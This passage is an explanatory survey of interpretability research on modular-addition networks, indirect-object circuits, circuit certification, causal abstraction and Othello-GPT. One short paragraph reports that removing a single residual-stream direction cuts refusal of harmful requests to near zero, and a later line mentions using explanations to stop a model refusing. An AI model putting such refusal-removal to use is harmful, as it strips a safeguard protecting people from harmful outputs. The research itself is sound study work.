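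### Structure that forms before the answers improve

The network soon answered all its training sums correctly but did badly on unseen ones. Its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100 percent only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking". According to Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, a researcher discovered it after going on holiday and leaving a training run on.

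Nanda and colleagues found that the method had formed before the seemingly sudden jump. They removed the five frequencies from the network's output at each stage of training and measured the error on the training sums. This should barely affect a network that has memorised its sums, because its memory is spread over all frequencies. In the first 1,400 passes this error fell along with the ordinary training error, so the network was memorising. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400 it rose because the network was coming to rely on the circles, although its ordinary errors on both training and unseen sums barely changed.

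The network got better at unseen sums only between passes 9,400 and 14,000, when weight decay removed the rest of the memorised solution. Weight decay is a standard addition to training that keeps pulling every weight towards zero, which favours compact solutions. The networks never generalised without it or something with a similar effect. When they had enough training data, they generalised without a delay.

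So someone who watched only the answers would have dated the change thousands of passes too late. The measurement is limited because it uses frequencies the researchers knew only from the finished network. Nanda and colleagues say they have no general way to predict when such a jump will come.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, proved for a simplified two-layer network that frequencies compete within each neuron. The frequency that starts out strongest and best aligned between the neuron's input and output weights comes to dominate, so the random starting weights determine which frequencies a network ends up with. Each neuron alone gives a noisy signal, but neurons with the same frequency and evenly spread offsets cancel each other's noise, much like a majority vote.

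In *Beyond Neural Collapse*, Tan, Gai and Zhang (2026) asked why training settles on a circle. Spreading 97 answers as far apart as possible would take 96 dimensions, while a circle takes two. They calculate that the wider spread improves the score only slightly and incurs a far larger weight decay penalty. On their account, the output weights form a circle first, and the embeddings follow because the corrections that train them pass through those weights.

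However, training does not always produce the pattern of one frequency per neuron, as Memana (2026) shows for a network with a single neuron in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*. The waves don't have to be smooth either. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) proves that idealised networks built from square waves also reach perfect accuracy as the number of neurons grows.

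### Similar networks, different methods

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) introduced the pizza method in *The Clock and the Pizza*. They trained two kinds of one-layer transformer on sums mod 59. One had ordinary attention, and the other had attention fixed to weight both numbers equally, so that it could not multiply them together. Both learned to add perfectly.

The pizza method predicts that the score of the correct answer depends on the difference between the two numbers, and it did in the fixed-attention network. When Zhong and colleagues reduced the embeddings to a single circle, that network got only 32.8 percent of sums right, and none for certain differences. With three circles, it got 91.4 percent right. The ordinary network got every sum right with three circles, and its accuracy did not depend on the difference. On single circles, the pizza formula accounted for 99 percent of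 the variation in the fixed-attention network's scores, and the clock formula for about 75 percent.

Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks with attention strengths between these extremes. As attention grew stronger, the networks switched sharply from the pizza method to the clock method, and wider networks needed stronger attention to switch. They suggest that extra width helps the ordinary layers more than it helps attention. Some networks may use both methods at once, on different circles.

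Many networks used neither. Only about a third of the one-layer networks that reached perfect accuracy had circular embeddings, as did about a tenth of the deeper ones. The embeddings of the others formed lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study. Networks trained on the same table of sums can therefore learn several mechanisms, and modest changes to the architecture affect which one they learn.

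### Are the clock and the pizza one algorithm?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, replied that clocks and pizzas both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem makes it possible to replace a sum with a large modulus with several sums with smaller ones. For example, 45 + 56 mod 91 can be worked out from sums mod 7 and mod 13, since 91 = 7 × 13. Divided by 7, the two numbers leave remainders 3 and 0, which add up to 3. Divided by 13, they leave 6 and 4, which add up to 10. The only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10, which matches 45 + 56 − 91.

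A prime modulus such as 59 cannot be split in this way. McCracken and colleagues argue that networks use approximate groups instead of exact remainders. A neuron with a given frequency becomes active when the answer lies on a certain stretch of that frequency's circle, so it narrows the answer down to the numbers on that stretch. Neurons with other frequencies narrow it down to other groups, and only the right answer has strong support at every frequency.

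A few frequencies are enough, because the number required grows only with the logarithm of n, the count of numbers on the dial. By their formula, when n = 113, four randomly chosen frequencies give at least a 50% chance that the right answer scores higher than every other answer by a tenth of the maximum score. For n = 1,000,000, twelve frequencies would be enough.

They found this slow growth in networks with ordinary attention, fixed attention and no attention. With a modulus of 66, the networks also favoured frequencies that divide 66 exactly, where the exact theorem applies. This supports their account, but the account would also fit a wide range of other results, because they acknowledge that any neuron whose input follows a wave will satisfy their definition of an approximate group. The real evidence is therefore that neurons do follow waves and that few frequencies suffice. However,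 a network with a single hidden layer and no trainable embeddings learned about n/2 frequencies rather than a few, and they do not know why.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, a paper from December of that year, went further and disputed that the clock occurs in practice. They start from a neuron whose input is cos(θa + φ) + cos(θb + ψ), where θa and θb are the angles of the two numbers and φ and ψ are fixed offsets. If φ = ψ for every neuron with that frequency, the input becomes

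(cos θa + cos θb) · cos φ − (sin θa + sin θb) · sin φ

The neurons then depend on only two quantities, cos θa + cos θb and sin θa + sin θb, which are twice the coordinates of the pizza midpoint. If the offsets differ freely, the neurons depend on all four coordinates (cos θa, sin θa, cos θb, sin θb). As the two angles vary independently, these coordinates trace out a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. Adding the first coordinate to the third and the second to the fourth projects the torus linearly onto the pizza disc. For 8 and 6, the four coordinates (−0.5, −0.87, −1, 0) become (−1.5, −0.87).

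In the trained models that Zhong and colleagues published, the supposed clock network also had a pizza disc in its first layer. Hundreds of newly trained networks with ordinary or fixed attention showed nearly the same pattern. The torus appeared in networks that received the two embeddings side by side. These results are good evidence that the first layers of clocks and pizzas are alike. The later steps could still differ, and Zhong and colleagues measured a clear difference in the final scores.

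Projecting the torus onto the disc also discards information. The pairs (1, 7) and (2, 8) are different points on the torus, but both fall at the centre of the disc. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues put the torus and the disc in one family, which is geometrically reasonable, but only the disc has weak spots like this one.

### Which level matters for comparing networks with people

Whether two of these networks use "the same algorithm" depends on how detailed the description is. McCracken and colleagues use "algorithm" for the strategy of the whole network, while earlier researchers used it for the calculation at one frequency. They compare their strategy to a standard search procedure that programmers can write with different data structures. All these networks solve the same problem, and most that researchers have analysed combine evidence from several circles. The networks may still differ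 in how they combine the two numbers on each circle, and their individual weights differ almost everywhere.

A network may seem to lack structure only because of the mathematical terms used to describe it. Earlier researchers had found that networks trained on modular multiplication used nearly all frequencies at once and seemed to have no simple method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to describing the networks with waves suited to addition. Multiplication mod 7, for example, becomes addition if one writes each nonzero number as a power of 3. Since 2 = 3² and 6 = 3³, their product is 3⁵, which is 5. When the paper describes the networks in these terms, it finds that they use few frequencies and follow the clock method again.

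To compare a network with human thought, we need to describe both by their intermediate quantities and the steps that combine them. This is roughly the level of Pylyshyn's strong equivalence. If we compared only their answers, any correct adder would match a person. Even two networks of the same design would fail to match if we compared individual weights, because training from different random starts gives them different weights.

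Someone working out 8 + 6 on a clock might add the numbers and subtract 12, count on six hours from 8, or picture the hour hand moving halfway round. Picturing the hand resembles the clock method, because both treat addition as turning. But a person is unlikely to picture five dials at once, each with the numbers in a different order, or to multiply sines and cosines. Beckmann and Queloz likewise see language models' use of different mechanisms in parallel as one way they differ from human thinking.

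The methods should also lead to different response times and errors. A person who counts up from the first number should take longer when the second is larger, while the network performs the same steps for every sum. A pizza network with only a few circles should do worst on numbers that are nearly opposite each other on the circle. A person who subtracts 12 has no obvious reason to find 1 + 7 harder than 1 + 6, even though 1 and 7 are opposite on a clock. A person can also switch to a 24-hour clock by subtracting 24 instead, but a network trained on sums mod 113 would need new training to make such a change.

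The small networks cannot have copied their method from people, because their training data contained only pairs of labels and the correct sums, with no worked steps, dials or cosines. Any likeness between these networks and a clock face arose by convergence, because modular numbers go round in a circle and weight decay favours a compact way of representing that.

This argument does not apply to language models, because their training text includes timetables, calendars and textbook chapters on modular arithmetic. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) cites a finding by Feucht and colleagues that a language model uses the same compact circuitry for ordinary addition and for questions such as which month comes six months after August. The small networks make it plausible that such circuitry can arise without human examples, but they cannot show that it did in a language model.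 A more direct test would be to train otherwise identical models on text with and without worked explanations and check whether the same circuitry forms in both.

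## Language models that solve one task with different circuits

As with the networks trained on clock arithmetic, it can be hard to say whether two language models use the same method. Researchers have studied this problem most closely on a small grammar task called indirect-object identification. Given the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object, who receives the drink. The task is convenient because the answer is one word and researchers can produce thousands of similar prompts by changing the names, the place and the object. A model can solve it with the simple rule of giving the name that occurs only once, so a correct answer is no evidence that the model represents giving and receiving as a human reader does.

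Most research on this task concerns attention heads. Each transformer layer has several heads working in parallel, and each head brings in its own selection of information from earlier tokens. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers with 12 heads each.

Researchers find the heads that matter using interchange interventions, often called "activation patching". *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes two versions. Both need a second prompt that lacks the crucial information, such as one with random names in place of the original ones. Putting a component's activations from the run on this second prompt into the normal run tests whether the component is necessary, and the reverse swap tests whether it is sufficient. Researchers first did this by hand, working back from the output, but programs now automate it. One of them, ACDC, goes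 through the connections between components and deletes each one whose removal changes the output by less than a set threshold. The remaining connections are the circuit, so its size depends partly on that threshold.

### Two heads or three

*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares circuits for this task in six models. (These are not the He and colleagues who studied modular addition.) One model is GPT-2 small. The other five come from a Stanford project that used the same layout as GPT-2 small and a single training recipe. Those five differ from one another only in their random seed, the number a program uses to generate random choices such as the starting weights. All six models get between 98.9 and 99.8 percent of the prompts right.

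The team paired each prompt with a donor prompt that repeats the other name, so that the right answer changes from Mary to John. They ran the original prompt but replaced the outputs of a few heads at its last word with those from the donor run. The swap succeeded if the model then rated John above Mary. They defined the circuit size as the smallest number of heads whose swap succeeds on more than 90 percent of prompt pairs. In each model, they tried every head, every pair of heads, and every combination of the 14 most influential heads on 2,048 prompt pairs.

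| Model | Correct answers | Best pair of heads | Best three heads | Circuit size at 90% | Circuit size at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 99.6% | 46.6% | 90.5% | 3 | 4 |
| Seed 21 | 99.2% | 96.3% | 99.7% | 2 | 2 |
| Seed 49 | 98.9% | 90.7% | 99.2% | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 81 | 99.7% | 97.5% | 99.9% | 2 | 2 |
| Seed 343 | 99.5% | 90.5% | 99.0% | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 777 | 99.8% | 95.6% | 99.7% | 2 | 2 |

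GPT-2 small needs three heads, and the five Stanford models need two each. This difference is not due to the seed alone, because OpenAI trained GPT-2 small separately and the Stanford models also scale their attention differently. The circuits in the Stanford models differ in size only at the stricter threshold of 95 percent. Exactly one pair of heads works in each Stanford model, and no two models have the same pair. But heads in the same layer work in parallel and their numbering is arbitrary, so a different head number within a layer does not by itself indicate a different circuit. The pair is in layers 8 and 10 in four of the models and in layers 8 and 9 in the fifth. This looks more like one arrangement with small variations than five separate solutions.

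The test also covers only part of the mechanism. It changes heads at the last word and leaves everything before that alone, including whatever detects that a name has occurred twice. A two-head circuit in this sense shows where a small change reverses the answer, but doesn't fully explain how the model finds the answer.

The same study included much smaller recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and feed their internal values back into themselves at every step. He and colleagues trained 30 of them to report whether the number of 1s so far was odd. Each had six hidden units, and all 30 learned the task perfectly. At the 90 percent threshold, the smallest set that carried the answer had two units in ten networks, three units in nineteen and four units in one.

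Circuit size can also change within one model. The team examined versions of the seed 21 model saved during the second half of training, when its accuracy stayed between 98.5 and 99.2 percent. At the 95 percent threshold, its circuit grew from two heads to three and later shrank back to two. Over the same period, the success rate of the best pair fell from 95.8 percent to about 94 and then rose to 96.3. The circuit size changed because this small drift crossed the researchers' chosen threshold, not because the model rebuilt its mechanism twice. Still, the result shows that a model can change internally while its accuracy stays steady. A larger change of this kind occurred in the clock-arithmetic networks, where circles formed long before the answers improved.

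### A twin without loops

Behaviour provides no evidence on some questions about mechanism. A proof by He and colleagues shows this for recurrent networks made of simple on-off units. Each such network has a feed-forward counterpart, in which signals never loop back, that gives every output with exactly the same probability after any chosen number of steps.

Suppose the recurrent network has four units and runs for two steps. Its twin has three layers of four units. The first layer holds the recurrent network's starting values. Each unit in the other two layers takes its input from the layer before and follows the same rule as its counterpart in the recurrent network. Because the rules are identical, the second layer matches the recurrent network's state after one step, and the third matches its final state.

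They also constructed a pair in which the feed-forward network is not an unrolled copy of the recurrent one. The recurrent network has four unreliable units, each of which computes whether an odd number of the other three are on. After two steps, the output equals the input whenever an even number of the four relevant computations were wrong, which happens 57.8 percent of the time. The feed-forward network passes the input along a chain of two links, each of which copies correctly with probability 0.697. Its output equals the input if both links are right or both are wrong, which also happens 57.8 percent of the time (0.697² + 0.303² ≈ 0.578). Setting the input and reading the output two steps later therefore cannot distinguish the networks. But integrated information, a quantity that one disputed theory identifies with consciousness, is 0.28 bits for the recurrent network and zero for the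 feed-forward one.

An investigator who records a single interior unit can reach odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right network after about 17 trials. The general proof also has a practical limit, because the twin needs another layer for every step. A twin for a thousand steps would have 1,001 layers, so an investigator who knew the system's size would have a clue to which network it was, as with Block's conversation machine.

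### What a claim about mechanism costs

Researchers who can intervene on a network still have to decide how many interventions are enough. He and colleagues derive a minimum that applies to any method. Let α be the accepted risk of certifying a false claim. Let D* be the information distance, which measures how well one intervention distinguishes, on average, the actual mechanism from the nearest mechanism that would make the claim false. Then a method that is sure to certify a true claim eventually needs, on average, at least

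log(1/α) / D*

interventions, where log is the natural logarithm. Each result is slightly more probable under one mechanism than under the other, and the logarithms of these ratios add up from trial to trial. The total grows by about D* per intervention and has to reach about log(1/α). At a 5 percent error level, log 20 is almost exactly 3, so if D* = 0.01 the minimum is about 300.

A distance of 0.01 arises, for example, when a set of heads succeeds on 94 percent of prompts and the claim is that it succeeds on more than 90 percent. For outcomes that are either success or failure, the distance between a true rate p and a threshold q is

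p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

With p = 0.94 and q = 0.90, this gives a distance of 0.0102 and a minimum of 293 interventions. If the true rate is 92 percent, the distance falls to 0.0024 and the minimum rises to about 1,260, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of interventions needed. Real tests need more than the minimum. For a gap of four points in one recurrent network, the team's own procedure took a median of 1,280 interventions, partly because it had to find the right set among 42 candidates.

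The number of trials needed therefore depends on how close the system is to the threshold, not on how large or striking the claim is. In GPT-2 small, the best three heads exceed 90 percent by only half a point, and certifying them took a median of about 94,000 interventions. For the model with seed 81, whose best pair exceeds the threshold by 7.5 points, 391 were enough. If D* is zero, as it is for the twins when an experimenter sees only inputs and outputs at the chosen delay, no number of trials is enough.

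Researchers usually estimate a circuit's success rate on a fixed batch of prompts. A study by He and colleagues measured how often this method led to accepting a false claim when several candidate circuits were compared and the claim was false by half a percentage point. It did so 38 percent of the time with 100 prompts and 16 percent of the time with 2,000. The errors arise because one of the candidates often does well by luck, and the researcher then reports that one.

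### What the 220 certificates cover

The team then applied the method to seven larger instruction-tuned models, with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters. The tasks involved indirect objects, capitals of countries and a multiple-choice question about colours. Before the live tests, the team registered each claim with a prediction of how many interventions it would need. They certified 220 of the 223 claims tested, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions for each, and 89 percent of the counts fell within the predicted range. The other three claims were probably true as well, but their best candidates succeeded 98.0 to 98.1 percent of the time, too close to the 98 percent threshold to certify within the limit of 200,000 interventions.

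All 220 claims had the form "at most k heads are enough to switch the answer on more than a given share of prompts". One working set establishes such a claim, but it doesn't show whether other sets work equally well, what the heads compute, whether the result holds for prompts unlike the team's templates, or whether fewer heads would be enough. To rule out a smaller circuit, the team had to test every smaller set, which took between 110,000 and 330,000 interventions when they covered all the pairs in a model. By showing both that k heads were enough and that fewer were not, the team found the exact circuit size in six of the 16 combinations of model and task. For recalling capitals, three Qwen2.5 models were all at least 99.9 percent accurate, but the circuit had two heads in the model with 1.5 billion parameters and three in both a smaller and a larger model.

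In a separate audit of refusals in five models, the team certified that removing one direction from the residual stream stops the model from refusing more than 90 percent of harmful requests. Refusal rates fell from between 65 and 91 percent to at most 1.4 percent. The dependence on this one direction was not apparent from the original rates.

### Many explanations of one small network

A certificate can show that an explanation passes a test, but other explanations may pass it too. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data could determine a single value for it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable in this sense. They chose networks small enough to list the candidate explanations.

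The main example computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler logic gates in several ways. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check for "first 1, second 0" and for "first 0, second 1", and output 1 if either holds. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and got every answer right.

They first looked for where the computation happens by running every possible sub-network alone, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. Then they looked for ways to label every neuron in those circuits as a logic gate that fits its activations. They found an average of about 536 complete labellings per circuit, more than 45,000 in total. They also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and searching for neurons that could hold each algorithm's intermediate steps.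 They found 159 placements that passed every interchange test, including at least one for each algorithm.

When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 by the first route and from 8 to 3,700 by the second. No network had exactly one explanation by the first route, and fewer than 2 percent did by the second.

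These numbers exaggerate the disagreement somewhat, because two circuits are counted separately even if they differ only by a harmless extra neuron or run the same algorithm on different neurons. However the circuits are counted, though, two different algorithms passed the same strict test in the same network. XOR also provides unusually weak evidence, because it has only four possible inputs apart from a little added noise, so an explanation that fits all four can't be tested on any others. When the team trained networks on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates, which suggests that richer tasks allow fewer explanations.

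### Different wiring, same computation

Bayat Makou and colleagues looked for the same problem in five real language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again, and the model had to copy the target. The researchers sorted words into four bands from rare to common, added a mixed condition, and ran ACDC three times per condition in every model. This produced 75 circuits for the same task.

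In the largest model, repeating the extraction with the same kind of words changed the circuit almost as much as changing the kind of words did. Two circuits from the same frequency band shared only 38.5 percent of their combined connections, and two from different bands shared 36.6 percent. A researcher who had extracted just one circuit for rare words and one for common words could easily have concluded that the model used two mechanisms.

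To find out whether the differences mattered, the team tested circuits on words from other bands. They started with the connections that all five conditions shared and added those that only one condition had. The added connections helped other bands 81 to 97 percent as much as their own, which suggests that they were not specialised. In the four larger models, a core of connections shared by most conditions recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. In interchange interventions, activations from one band could also replace those from another.

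To check that their tests could detect two mechanisms where they existed, the team trained small transformers that had to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another. Ablation confirmed that the two rules used different components, and the tests detected both mechanisms. In the Pythia models, however, the circuits were not fully interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits for rarer words got 92.1 percent right on common words, while circuits for common words got only 71.7 percent right on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, since the circuits for rarer words are larger and include most of the connections in the circuits for common words. Their tests could not detect specialisation at particular word positions or in features inside a component.

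In the GPT-2 comparison, He and colleagues tried every pair of heads, so the circuits they found are not the result of an incomplete search. But circuits with different numbers of heads could still carry out the same steps and just divide the work differently, and we cannot tell from circuit size alone whether they do.

Sun and Toneva tried to compare mechanisms across models without first describing them in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026). They make variants of each model by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave the mechanism unchanged. They check whether a variant's activations are closer to those of its own original than to those of the other model, ignoring differences that multiplying by a fixed matrix can remove. If neither original is reliably closer, the two models probably share a mechanism, and the score is near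 1. The method distinguished hand-built transformers that checked a list by sorting it from ones that checked it by counting. On indirect objects, the average score was 0.73 within the Pythia family and 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, but only 0.13 across the two. This agrees with earlier research that found different circuits in the two families. However, models in one family also share training data, which may make their activations similar for reasons unrelated to the algorithm.

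### When a network implements an algorithm

All these comparisons need a definition of what it means for a network to carry out an algorithm. Most researchers who use interchange interventions take theirs from causal abstraction. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates it with an algorithm that has four inputs, each 0 or 1. One step checks whether the first two inputs are equal, another checks whether the last two are equal, and a final step checks whether those two results agree.

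A neural network with eight hidden neurons can implement it. The first hidden neuron computes x₁ − x₂ and the second computes x₂ − x₁, with zero in place of any negative result. If the inputs are equal, both neurons are at 0. If not, one is at 1 and the other at 0. So "the first two inputs are equal" corresponds to "these two neurons have the same value", and another pair of neurons does the same for the last two inputs. The definition then requires the correspondence to survive interventions:

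τ(network after intervention i) = algorithm after the matching intervention ω(i)

Here τ translates the network's activations into values of the algorithm's variables, and ω translates a change to the network into a change to the algorithm. If a researcher sets the first pair of neurons to the values they would have for unequal inputs, the network's output must change exactly as the algorithm's output would if the researcher overwrote the result of its first check.

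The definition doesn't specify which translation to use, so a well-chosen translation can itself perform the computation it is supposed to find in the machine. In an example from Geiger and colleagues, a second machine checks whether the first two inputs are equal, but it computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, without a separate check for the last two. A translation can work out the missing check from the first check and the final answer, because the answer is 1 when the two checks agree. Under that translation, the second machine implements the original algorithm, as long as "changing the second check" may mean changing the answer in a way that depends on the first check.

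The same trick can make the lookup table for sums appear to carry, though it never does, because the translation does all the arithmetic. For example, the question 47 + 38 translates as "final digit 5, carry 1, tens total 7". Replacing it with 41 + 34, which translates as "final digit 5, no carry, tens total 7", switches off the carry. The table then returns 75 instead of 85, as the carrying machine would. A suitable replacement exists for every sum that has a carry.

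He and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Sutter and colleagues, *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, as a warning that causal abstraction is too permissive. A network's activations often still contain enough information to reconstruct the input. An unrestricted translation can reconstruct it, compute any intermediate step of any algorithm that gives the right answers, and produce replacement activations that lead to the required output. Almost any such algorithm can then be aligned with the network, so a perfect score on the interchange test means little unless the translation was restricted beforehand.

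### Which explanations to keep

One reply is to restrict the translation, for example by requiring each variable to have its own group of neurons. This rules out finding a carry in the lookup table, because no part of the table holds one. But a strict rule can also exclude a real variable that is spread over many shared neurons, as features in superposition are. A restriction also doesn't guarantee a single answer, since the 159 placements in the XOR network were all on specific sets of neurons. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem either. Méloux and colleagues doubt that a quite different explanation should be rejected because it needs one more neuron, and they suggest also requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network that it leaves out.

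Another reply, which Geiger and colleagues favour, is to choose a translation by how well it generalises and predicts. A researcher could fix the translation on some inputs and then use it to predict the effect of interventions on others. The carry in the lookup table passes this test for numbers below 100 but fails at 147 + 38, which is not in the table. The test is most useful when there are many new inputs to try, so language models may be easier cases than XOR in this one respect.

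Researchers can also accept several explanations. Méloux and colleagues point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world differently but predict the same results. Any explanation that supports the right intervention may be enough for someone who wants to stop a model from refusing or to predict when it will fail.

Comparing a network with a person is more demanding, but it does not always require narrowing the explanations to one. If every explanation that passes the tests includes a carrying step, a researcher can conclude that the network carries, even without knowing which neurons do it. If only some of the explanations include one, the researcher cannot tell whether the network's method matches the schoolchild's.

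## Models trained on Othello moves and planetary orbits

Researchers can choose between explanations of a network more easily when they know the process that generated its training data, because they can look for that process inside the network. They call an internal representation of such a process a world model. Experiments with the board game Othello suggest that a network can learn one from lists of moves alone. But experiments with planetary orbits at first suggested that a network can predict where planets go without learning anything about gravity. The results disagree partly because the tests measured different things.

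### A board that the network never saw

Othello players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board, which starts with four discs in the centre. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A move can therefore change discs far from the new one, so a list of moves does not directly show the current colour of each disc.

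Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT on such lists. It had 60 tokens, one for each square outside the centre, and nothing in the input showed that C4 is next to B4. Its only training task was to predict the next move. One version saw 20 million games of random legal moves, and another saw about 112,000 games from human championships. The first version's top choice was illegal 0.01 percent of the time and the second's 5.17 percent, against 93.29 percent for an untrained network. To rule out memorisation, the team picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another version without any game that began with it. On sequences it had never seen, this version's error rate was 0.02 percent.

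The team then trained probes to read each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes, which use only weighted sums, got at least 20 percent of the squares wrong, not much better than the error rate of about 27 percent on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer got only 1.7 percent wrong at the network's best layer, compared with about 26 percent on an untrained network.

To test whether the network uses this board, Li and colleagues adjusted its activations in small steps until the probe classified one disc as the other colour. They repeated the adjustment at every layer from the fourth onwards, because later layers also draw on earlier activations that still encode the old board. Then they compared the network's top moves with the legal moves on the edited board, counting both illegal moves included and legal moves missed. The network made an average of 0.12 errors per position,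 compared with 2.68 when they left the activations alone. On boards that no legal game can reach, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59, which is especially strong evidence because no game in the training data could have contained those boards.

### Mine and yours

The linear probes had failed because they were looking for the wrong categories. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, relabelled each disc as "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. With these labels, a linear probe's best accuracy rose from about 75 percent to 99.6 percent. (Nanda also led the clock-arithmetic study.)

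The two labellings contain the same information if one knows whose turn it is, but a weighted sum cannot convert one into the other. If "mine" is +1 and "yours" is −1, and black to move is +1 and white to move is −1, then a disc is black when the two numbers multiply to +1. The black cases, (+1, +1) and (−1, −1), are opposite corners of a square, and the white cases are the other two corners, so no straight line separates black from white. This is the XOR problem again, which a probe with a hidden layer can solve, so the earlier probe had been doing some of the conversion itself.

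The labels "mine" and "yours" suit the task because both players follow the same rules, so with these labels one set of rules can cover every turn. Nanda and colleagues admit that this seems sensible only in hindsight, and they warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network. They also found attention heads that bring in information only from every other move, which a network would need to separate one player's moves from the other's.

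The new categories also made the edits simpler. To turn a disc from "yours" to "mine", the team added a fixed direction to the residual stream at each layer. This left an average of 0.10 errors, against 2.72 without the edit. Erasing a disc in the same way left 0.02 errors. Adding one fixed direction is more convincing than searching with a long series of small adjustments, because a search can more easily find an unrelated change that happens to produce the right moves.

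The network's internal board does not fully explain its moves, however. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the network's legal moves were often correct at an earlier layer than the first at which their probe read all 64 squares correctly. The network may use a shortcut late in the game, when most of the board is full and an empty square is more likely to be legal. Yet edits to the internal board still worked at that stage, with 0.11 errors against 1.99, so the team suspects that several circuits contribute.

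Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the experiment with seven language models, including GPT-2, Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. They report that all seven learned the board layout with very similar features, and that accuracy reached 99 percent in a test that needed no labelled boards. The finding is therefore unlikely to be specific to one network.

### What a successful probe leaves open

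The moves in an Othello game determine the board, so a powerful enough probe could work out the board from any activations that preserve the list of moves. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this risk. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to label words with 45 grammatical tags such as noun and verb. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can get these tags right only by memorising which word has which tag.

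They call the difference between the two accuracies the probe's selectivity.

| Probe | Grammatical tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes do equally well on grammar, but the one with 1,000 hidden units does almost as well on nonsense, so its success is weak evidence about ELMo. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may simply make it easier to identify the word.

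*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents selectivity as the check on whether a probe has read a property or fitted something else, but the measure has critics. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but has only one tag in the control task, so the control rewards pure memorisation and is little like language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that got 74.48 percent of the random tags right, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. That made it the least selective probe in the study, although another of the study's tests had suggested the opposite. A high control score is not entirely due to the probe, because the activations identify the word, which helps with random tags too.

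A control works best when it targets a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether transplanting activations from a language model's written-out reasoning will succeed. Transplants from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations from the same position. All 50 main probes outperformed these controls, which shows that they detected more than position.

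An untrained network preserves some information about the moves in an Othello game, but the probe with a hidden layer still got about a quarter of the squares wrong when applied to one. The probe evidently could not reconstruct the board from such a record by itself, which rules out the most obvious shortcut. The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" has even less capacity to reconstruct the board, and the edits show that the directions it found affect the model's moves.

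### A board built from many small rules

None of this explains how Othello-GPT works out the board. A person would set up the pieces and replay the game, turning over discs after each move. The network cannot use one layer per move, because a game can last 60 moves and it has eight layers. It also cannot finish the board for one move and update it from the early layers onward for the next. Attention reads earlier tokens only at the same depth, so a board finished in a late layer is not available to the early layers that process the next move.

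*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report from July 2024, gives evidence that the network combines many local rules instead. One rule is that if someone plays A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the player who just moved, because the move may well have captured discs along the row. This is sometimes wrong, since the capture may have been in another direction, and later layers then correct the mistake.

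Othello has 1,036 patterns of discs that can make a move legal. The team found 610 neurons that each detect one or more of these patterns almost perfectly, and such neurons in three of the later layers covered 75.2 percent of the patterns. When the team silenced pattern neurons in the middle and later layers, the probability of the corresponding move fell by an average of only 1.5 percent, while other moves barely changed. Silencing the pattern neurons in the last layer raised the probability by 15 percent, so these neurons seem to suppress legal moves. The team thinks this helps the network spread its predictions evenly, as predicting random games requires.

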